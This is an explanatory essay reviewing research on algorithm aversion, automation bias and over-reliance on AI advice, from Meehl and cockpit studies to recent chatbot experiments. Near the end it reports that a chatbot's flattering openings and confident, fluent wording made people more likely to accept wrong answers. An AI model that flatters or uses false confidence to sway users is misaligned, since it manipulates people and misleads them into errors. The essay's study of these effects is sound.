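# Will human distrust of machine outputs slow AI's real-world impact?

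## What would it mean for distrust to slow AI?

Software now offers advice on diagnoses, loans, legal arguments and flight paths, but a person often still decides whether to act on it. Distrust of machine outputs is the reluctance of these people, or of the institutions that employ them, to believe what the software produces. Psychologists and engineers studied this reluctance for decades before today's AI systems arrived. Forecasters have recently taken an interest in it too, and some expect it to hold back AI's effect on the economy and society even if the systems keep improving fast.

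Research gives these forecasters mixed support. Some studies document *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgement even where a machine is at least as accurate. Others document *automation bias*, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Some experiments also find *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to the same advice when told it came from a machine. Aversion would slow AI's impact, while automation bias would speed it up but also let the machine's mistakes through.

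### Where the two bodies of research began

Work on aversion grew out of a dispute in psychology over clinical and statistical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the accuracy of an expert's informal judgement of a case with that of a formula applied to the same data. In all of the about 20 studies he had, the formula did at least as well. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favoured the expert. Most professionals still went on using their own judgement. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out two limits to the finding: it covers questions with a small set of possible answers, and it compares the two methods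 on their average performance. Meehl described a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should *override* the formula, meaning depart from its recommendation.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a 1980 memorandum for the US space agency NASA, Wiener and Curry argued that engineers could already automate many of a crew's tasks and should ask whether to do so. In one of their cases, an airliner crew near Miami in 1972 was busy with a landing-gear light that would not come on, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground. In another, a captain ignored three automatic warnings, landed much too fast and ran off the end of the runway. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later put pilots through simulated flights and, in *Automation bias*, described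 the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and checking.

### The claim and its steps

A useful definition is that distrust slows AI if, at a given level of AI capability, the effect on the world comes later than it would if people relied on AI outputs exactly as far as their accuracy warrants. Suppose a hospital shelves a scan-reading tool because it misses tumours. The tool's errors caused that delay, and the doctors' distrust was a correct response to them. The difference may not matter to a forecaster who only wants a date, but it affects what happens next, because warranted doubt should fade as the errors do, while unwarranted doubt may persist after the tool has improved.

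For doubt to become delay, four things have to happen in order:

1. A person doubts an AI system's output.
2. The person therefore acts on it less.
3. The person's organisation therefore adopts the system less, or later.
4. The effect on the world therefore comes later.

If any one of these fails, so does the claim, at least as an account of delay that starts with individual doubters. Partial failures also compound. In an invented example, a rise in doubt cuts by 40% the share of AI outputs that people say they would accept. If half of that cut shows up in what they do, half of the remainder reaches their organisations' decisions, and half of what is left reaches the wider world, the final cut is 5%.

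### Doubting an output and ignoring it

*Trust* is an attitude, what a person says or feels about a system, while *reliance* is a behaviour, whether the person acts on the system's output. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, a review by two engineers, Lee and See (2004), which places trust in the middle of a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't. For example, an operator who trusts an aid may still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among these. Low use of an AI system and distrust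 reported in surveys are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that distrust may not stop people from following an AI's advice. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of them still ended up agreeing with the chatbot. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. Doubt did reduce agreement, which was 95% in a group whose chatbot had been right every time. The researchers had also chosen a fifth question that each student felt unsure about, which makes people easier to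 persuade.

Other studies point the same way, but less precisely. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, because social considerations influenced their reliance more than their opinion of its competence did. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trusting the system and following its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. This figure should be treated cautiously because the correlation was negative within each of the three groups that the paper reports separately.

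### From one user to the wider world

Staff opinions only partly determine whether an organisation adopts a system. In 1974 the US Congress mandated a device that warns pilots when they are flying dangerously close to the ground. Wiener and Curry report that pilots often denounced it for its false alarms, yet crashes into terrain fell dramatically once it was in service. The pilots' distrust did not prevent the device's adoption or cancel its benefits. Lee and See, however, cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the expected benefits.

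Organisations can also hold back a system that their staff would happily use. An *institutional check* is a rule or procedure that can stop an AI system or an AI output from taking effect. It may be *pre-approval*, which a system must pass before anyone may use it, or *human review*, in which a person must approve each output. Because the doubt is built into the rule, it can delay AI even when the people following the rule have no doubts themselves.

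The last step, from adoption to effect, depends on how AI changes the world. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use through people, firms and institutions. *Takeoff* is a period in which AI capability, or its effect on the world, grows much faster than before, often because AI speeds up AI research. Where the effect depends on diffusion, reluctant organisations can delay it, although one firm's refusal matters less if a competitor uses the technology instead. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this gradual process, in which inventions become products that users then adopt, with one in which the decisive progress happens in relative isolation inside a research lab. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues for the faster view and expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. The doubts of nurses and loan officers would do little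 to slow such a loop, though doubts inside the lab might slow it.

### Counting both kinds of error

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. That gives four outcomes, two of which are errors. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. The table sorts 100 invented yes-or-no decisions in which the AI system gives the right answer 80 times.

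| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 64 (appropriate reliance) | 16 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| **Advice is wrong** | 10 (over-reliance) | 10 (justified override) | 20 |

The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the person rejects, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The same person is therefore both too doubtful and too trusting. Under-reliance causes more mistakes, but over-reliance has a much higher rate, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from this table.

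The person ends up with 74 right answers, 64 from accepting good advice and 10 from rejecting bad advice. Accepting everything would have given 80. Suppose the person becomes more suspicious of all the advice, and acceptance falls by ten percentage points in each row, to 56 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance drops from 50% to 40%, but under-reliance rises from 20% to 30%, and the person's total falls to 68 right answers. Indiscriminate doubt lowers the total when the system is usually right, though it would raise the total if the system were usually wrong.

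Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI system that was right on 75% of the cars. Participants overrode the system in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. In the table's terms, they rejected about 28% of the right advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. They reached the correct answer about 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. Richer displays made participants more compliant but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The fullest display added separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, along with written explanations. With it, participants accepted 77.4% of right advice, up from 67.8% with the barest display,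 but rejected only 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

A weakness of the simple table is that it counts people as over-reliant even when they would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided. Some researchers therefore record a first answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases in which the two differ. Under that scheme, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out, over-reliance means starting with the right answer, receiving wrong advice and switching. If the person in the invented example had already made 6 of those 10 mistakes alone, the advice would have caused only 4. This narrower count is closer to automation bias, which by definition covers only errors that people would otherwise have avoided. Researchers have not settled on either method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the simple version,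 ten used the narrower one and two used another scheme. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice from the start, so their figures belong with the simple version and cannot separate mistakes people would have made anyway from those the advice caused.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Many decisions involve a number and not a yes or no: a price, a dose, a probability. For these, researchers use the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits the index to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. The formula is:

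weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a person values a painting at 100, hears that an AI system values it at 140, and settles on 120. The weight is (120 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100), or 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it outright. The index is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 101 and the final answer is 103, the weight is 3, which is a poor measure of the person's trust in the AI.

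The right weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is compared with the person's own first estimate, so a low weight is not by itself a sign of aversion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models the weight a person gives advice as *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is how precise they take the advice to be relative to their own estimate. A more precise source is one whose errors scatter less widely. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to *r* = 1, which means the owner of the painting considers the system as precise as their own estimate.

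Whether that is a mistake depends on the true value of *r*. Suppose the system's errors are unrelated to the owner's. If the system is four times as precise as the owner, the right weight for its advice is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and the owner should have gone to 132 instead of stopping at 120. If it is only a quarter as precise, the right weight is 0.2 and the best estimate is 108, so an answer of 120 relies on the system too much. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a low weight reflects aversion or good judgment unless the experiment also reports the accuracy of both the advice and the first estimates.

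## When do people reject machine advice that is better than their own?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) measured the accuracy of both the people and the machine in five studies with about 2,400 participants. The paper also gave algorithm aversion its name.

### Watching the machine make mistakes

In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about a real past student, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast the student's percentile among classmates on a measure that combined grades, fellow students' respect and early career success. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by the number of airline passengers departing from them. For each task, the researchers built a statistical model that used the same information the participants had.

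The first study split people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true answers. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to make one choice for all ten students.

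In all four studies that compared these groups, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it had usually been more accurate. Across the five studies, the model's forecasts were closer on average for 83% of the people who saw both sets. Seeing human mistakes did not similarly discourage people from betting on the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after practising without seeing the model, a difference that could be due to chance.

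People who chose their own forecasts over the model's tended to be less accurate and earn less. In the first study, people's paid forecasts missed by about 27 percentiles on average, compared with 22 for the model's. In the larger airline study, people missed by 8.3 ranks and the model by 4.3. Betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78 in the first study, compared with $1.38 for betting on oneself. In the airline study, where the maximum was a dollar, the averages were 49 cents and 30 cents.

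Some of the lost confidence was warranted. In the larger airline study, people with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. Their mistake was to penalize the model for errors smaller than the ones they tolerated in themselves.

In the last study, participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and those who had watched the model were again less likely to pick it, so the effect did not depend on people defending their own work. In the smaller airline study, the drop in choosing the model among people who had seen it outperform human forecasts could have been due to chance, and Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained weaker results in similar earlier studies. They therefore repeated the study with over 1,000 people and found a clear drop.

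### A small amount of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal publication 2018), they asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use them.

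The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. People allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average, so they were close to accepting them unchanged.

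A third study tested whether this willingness lasts once people have used the model and learned how large the errors were. More than 80% of participants in every group still chose to use it in some form for another round. Those who chose to adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the estimates unchanged. People who could adjust them without limit missed by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5.

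Another experiment in the same paper offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. People seem to want some say over any outside forecast, and here they preferred the machine's, which complicates the idea that they distrust machines as such. Much everyday software already lets users edit a draft or change a suggested figure before acting on it. Aversion that comes from having to accept advice unchanged or reject it should therefore delay these tools less than it delays systems that decide alone.

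### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was off by only one pound. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%).

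*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, provides a benchmark for these weights. The typical weight is 0.32 when an adviser's description suggests low quality, 0.37 when it is neutral and 0.48 when it suggests high quality. Participants in the photograph experiment thus gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as people usually give a good adviser's, though they knew almost nothing about it except that it was an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

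People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. If all these people are equally precise and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5 for the single person and almost 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave average weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they fell further short of the best weight with the algorithm, even though they relied on it more. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes more recent research that also found people use advice less than they could.

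Logg and colleagues reused the airline task to see why their results differed from those of 2015, but they didn't show anyone the model's record. Some people chose between the model and another participant, and others between the model and themselves. Both groups had the same confidence in the model, but fewer people chose it over themselves than over another participant. The table shows these shares alongside those from the follow-up on adjustable forecasts. Because the tasks and participants differ, only comparisons within a single experiment are exact.

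| Experiment | Choice offered | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Algorithm or another participant | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Algorithm or oneself | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores, laboratory | Fixed algorithm or oneself, average error stated | 32% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores, laboratory | Same, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
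| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores, online | Fixed algorithm or oneself, average error stated | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores, online | Same, with adjustments of up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. Before they saw any errors, participants in the 2015 studies also preferred the model or had no clear preference. The 2015 paper does not claim that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers often cited it as proof that they do.

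Professionals may be less willing than the public to use machine advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber attacks, to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, less than the 30% or so found in earlier studies. When the advice carried the algorithm label, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's, though this result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. Since the professionals discounted human advice too, their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than dislike of machines. It would still slow AI's impact, because professionals often decide whether to act on an output. Researchers have found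 a similar habit in radiologists.

### Why people hold back

The first proposed cause is that people forgive machines less than they forgive humans. The 2015 experiments suggest a possible reason, since participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently but humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to keep making the same error and a human to learn from it. That belief was more accurate for a fixed formula than it is for software that developers keep improving.

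Another explanation is that people's willingness to take machine advice depends on the task. *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (Castelo et al., 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks they consider subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks they consider objective. Describing a task in more measurable terms made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. In the attraction experiment, people predicting romantic interest gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from 48 strangers. This seems to contradict the finding, but the task asked for a number on a scale, and the human advice came from strangers. Earlier studies of book, film and joke recommendations found that people preferred their friends' suggestions to a computer's, and friends know something about a person's taste that an algorithm may not.

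People may also reject machine advice because they believe their own case is unusual. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (Longoni et al., 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from a computer than from a human provider, even when told that both were equally accurate. The resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more different from others, and it weakened when the researchers described the care as tailored to the patient. This resembles Meehl's broken leg, the unusual fact that a formula misses, except that patients assume such a fact exists but cannot name it.

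The last cause is that people judge an AI system by what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux argue in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) that when a system fails at something easy for a person, people conclude that it must be bad at harder things too. This inference is reasonable about another human, but an AI system can fail an easy question and still be very good at difficult ones. In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs about AI performance and led some of them to make poor choices about using it. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, unhelpful answers damaged trust more when they were less like what a human would have said.

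Research on other systems partly supports this account. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated software that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone lowered its rating by about 30 points, even when the person was barely visible. The rating fell about 12 points further when a human would easily have seen the person. The error itself therefore mattered more than how obvious it was. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. It also found that people tend to overestimate AI performance relative to their own. The same reasoning can therefore lead people to trust an AI too much if they first see it succeed impressively.

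### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a better idea of the typical size of the effect. Their measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Here a negative *d* means people prefer humans to AI. If ratings of an adviser on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of -0.21 is a drop of about 0.3 points and a *d* of -0.50 is a drop of 0.75.

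These effect sizes can be converted into acceptance rates if we assume that willingness to accept advice follows a bell curve. If half of people would accept a piece of advice from a human, about 42% would accept it from an AI system at a *d* of -0.21, and about 31% at a *d* of -0.50. If 90% would accept it from a human, the figures would be 86% and 78%. The same effect therefore lowers acceptance more when people are undecided than when nearly everyone already wants the advice.

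Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The average effect favoured AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans where either was missing (*d* = -0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a case that meets both conditions, and therapy and job interviews as cases where people want someone to recognise their circumstances.

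People seem to prefer humans even to AI that they consider more capable when they also want personal treatment. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis without eight outliers and finds a *d* of -0.43 in these cases, about as strong as the aversion to AI that people consider less capable. Results vary widely, though. Even when people see AI as more capable and do not want personal treatment, the range that should contain 80% of new results runs from -0.14 to 0.67, so some studies will still find a preference for humans. The articles in the supplement's list date from 2000 to 2022, too early to cover most of the chatbots that people now use.

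Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, collected 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a smaller average effect (*d* = -0.21). Responses were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. Robots drew the most negative responses, whereas Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for software. The disagreement may reflect thin evidence, because the Zehnle team's *Descriptive Statistics* output lists only 13 effects involving robots.

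Neither average measures algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the pooled studies compare how people react to AI and to humans, not how accurate each is. Some of the reluctance may have been sound judgement about weak systems.

### From stated preference to real use

Many of these experiments ask what people think of an adviser, or what they would do in an imagined situation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. Decision-makers preferred human advice, but less strongly when the matter felt remote or had little to do with them. A person may rate an AI system's health plan as highly as a doctor's and still be more willing to adopt the doctor's.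 Opinion polls that ask people to judge AI as bystanders could therefore understate their reluctance to act on its advice.

In the Zehnle team's data, by contrast, aversion was smaller in studies that came closer to real conditions. The findings are compatible because having to act may raise the stakes and so strengthen the preference for a human, while a realistic setting lets people see a useful output instead of only reading that "an AI" produced it. The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that stated intentions can also be misleading.

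Even experiments that pay for accuracy are an imperfect guide to working life. A participant who picks the wrong forecaster loses a dollar or two and never uses the model again, while an employee may use a tool hundreds of times, see colleagues use it, and have a manager who expects it. These conditions can reduce aversion to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways of overcoming this aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. One promising change is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful, which they also learn without any intervention as a technology spreads.

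Aversion appears to be shrinking. The Zehnle team found that responses became less negative over the two decades their data cover. *Not all AI is created equal*, published by Esade, the university of one team member, says the decline in aversion was especially sharp after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared in 2022. Judgements of AI's competence changed most, and in the most recent years people rated AI and humans about equally competent. However, only about 28% of the effects measure judgements of competence, and another 30% measure behaviour. The trend may also partly reflect a change in what researchers study, since experiments from 2010 and 2024 test very different machines.

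If people now doubt AI's competence less, their wish for personal treatment may become the main reason they resist it. That resistance would last longest in therapy, hiring and parts of medicine. It may weaken even there, since Zehnle et al. also found that people respond better to AI that seems to recognise what is particular about them.

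## When do people accept machine advice that is wrong?

In most experiments on aversion to machine advice, the advice is better than people's own judgement. Research on automation bias examines what happens when the advice fails, classically when a person watches instruments with the help of an automatic monitor. Missing a problem because the monitor raised no alarm is an *omission error*, as when a nurse overlooks a falling pulse because no alarm sounded. Following a wrong instruction from the monitor, without checking other evidence or despite it, is a *commission error*, as when a nurse gives a drug because the screen recommends it, although the patient's chart lists an allergy to it.

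### With and without an automatic monitor

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without an automated monitor. *Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitor that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the monitor could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

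The session contained 100 events. The monitor did not flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

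These figures cover only the events on which the monitor failed. On the other 88, students with the monitor gave 83.03 correct responses on average, compared with 71.85 for students without it. The monitor therefore added about 11 correct responses on those events and its failures removed about 6 on the rest, so students who had it gave about 5 more correct responses overall. Skitka and colleagues stress in their summary of the published paper that people without the monitor did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design. That is fair for the events the monitor got wrong, but an organisation that counted all errors equally would still have had reason to install it.

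The students underestimated the monitor's reliability. They estimated it at about 82%, but it was 94% for both announcing events and giving instructions. Students who felt that the monitor let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### How attention drifts away

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the best-known explanation, which traces both kinds of error to attention. An operator usually has several tasks, and the automated one competes with the manual ones for attention. In the experiments the review covers, people monitor a machine poorly when they also have other work to do, but the problem is much smaller when monitoring is their only job.

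When a machine has a good record, the task it handles looks like the safest one to neglect. Someone who checked every instruction from Skitka's monitor would usually find nothing wrong. People also catch more failures when a machine's reliability varies over time than when it stays constant, since a steady record gives them little reason to check.

As attention moves to the manual tasks, people check the raw instruments less often. Some look at the right instrument but don't take in what it shows. These lapses have no consequences while the machine works, so the habit grows stronger. They lead to omission or commission errors only when the machine fails.

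Experience does little to restore monitoring, because practice with a reliable machine consists mostly of the successes that led people to stop checking. Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts, including pilots, as well as in novices. Instructions can change what people intend to do, but they don't remove the other tasks that compete for their attention. Noticing a failure does more than practice or instructions to get people checking again.

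Skitka tested several remedies in another experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the monitor's instructions, some that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Students told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those told they must followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Teaching students about the errors lowered the average to 2.59. Showing the word "Verify" and working in pairs made no detectable difference, and none of the remedies reduced omission errors.

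Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although a specific warning cut commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, by about a third. Someone who has been warned can check a wrong instruction, but a missing alarm gives them no cue to check anything. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations into responding with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of the errors.

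### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The students in the flight experiment had an accurate gauge next to each wrong instruction, but people who ask a chatbot a question often have only their own knowledge to check the answer against. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

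Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people in which participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Those who consulted it followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they were slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

Wrong machine advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those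 who could ask it declined 6% of the time. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76.

The advice affected people even when they did not ask for it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, they declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. The researchers also tried several stronger models, which were often right on most of the questions, so the experiments show how people respond to such errors but not how often they encounter them.

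Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people stop following a chatbot that is repeatedly wrong. In the first, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. A second experiment removed this feedback. A third, with 420 students, gave feedback to a random half and ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many of the students who chatted with the chatbot agreed with it on the last question, where it always argued against their first answer.

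| Student's first answer to the last question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The researchers estimated that about 40% of unsure students would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% of confident students, so the raw percentages overstate the chatbot's influence on the unsure group. In both groups, students learned from the chatbot's errors only when they saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the chatbot measurably less persuasive.

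Students without feedback did notice some of the errors. Over the first four questions of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet students who had resisted a false argument did not then treat the chatbot as unreliable.

This helps reconcile these experiments with the research on aversion. The participants who lost confidence in a statistical model in the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had also learned the true answer after each forecast. People seem to trust a machine less when they see its errors, but to keep following it when they don't see them. Participants also tended to agree with the chatbot from the start. In the fourth experiment, they deferred to it in 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any track record.

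Paying people for accuracy seems to help less than giving them feedback, though the studies used different tasks, which limits the comparison. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people with access to the AI asked it slightly less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Shaw and Nave gave half of the 450 people in their experiment both a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this combination raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. In the study by Jones and colleagues, which offered no reward for accuracy, feedback alone lowered confident students' agreement with the always-wrong chatbot from 48% to 21%.

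Knowing a subject does not always protect people from wrong machine advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert were not. Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking followed wrong advice less, while people with more trust in AI followed it more. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that experience helped modestly. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for participants recruited online.

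### Confident wording and agreeable reasons

Unlike a gauge, a chatbot can add reasons, reassurance and a tone of certainty to its answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated chatbot answers recognised fewer errors as the language became more fluent and plausible. It also cites research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which people put more trust in answers with phrases such as "I am sure" and in longer answers, even when the longer ones were less accurate.

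*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated how often confident wording would lead people into error. Bilingual participants saw AI answers in English and another language, and relied on the confidently worded ones 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the model's confident answers that were wrong. In the language with 79% reliance, about 15% of the confident answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong, so about 12% of its confident answers would be both wrong and accepted. This assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, so the estimate is too high if they can spot some of the errors.

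Extra explanation does not reliably help people spot wrong advice. When Mishra and colleagues tested advice on car prices, fuller displays made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, the chatbot was more successful at changing the person's answer when its opening message contained flattery. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

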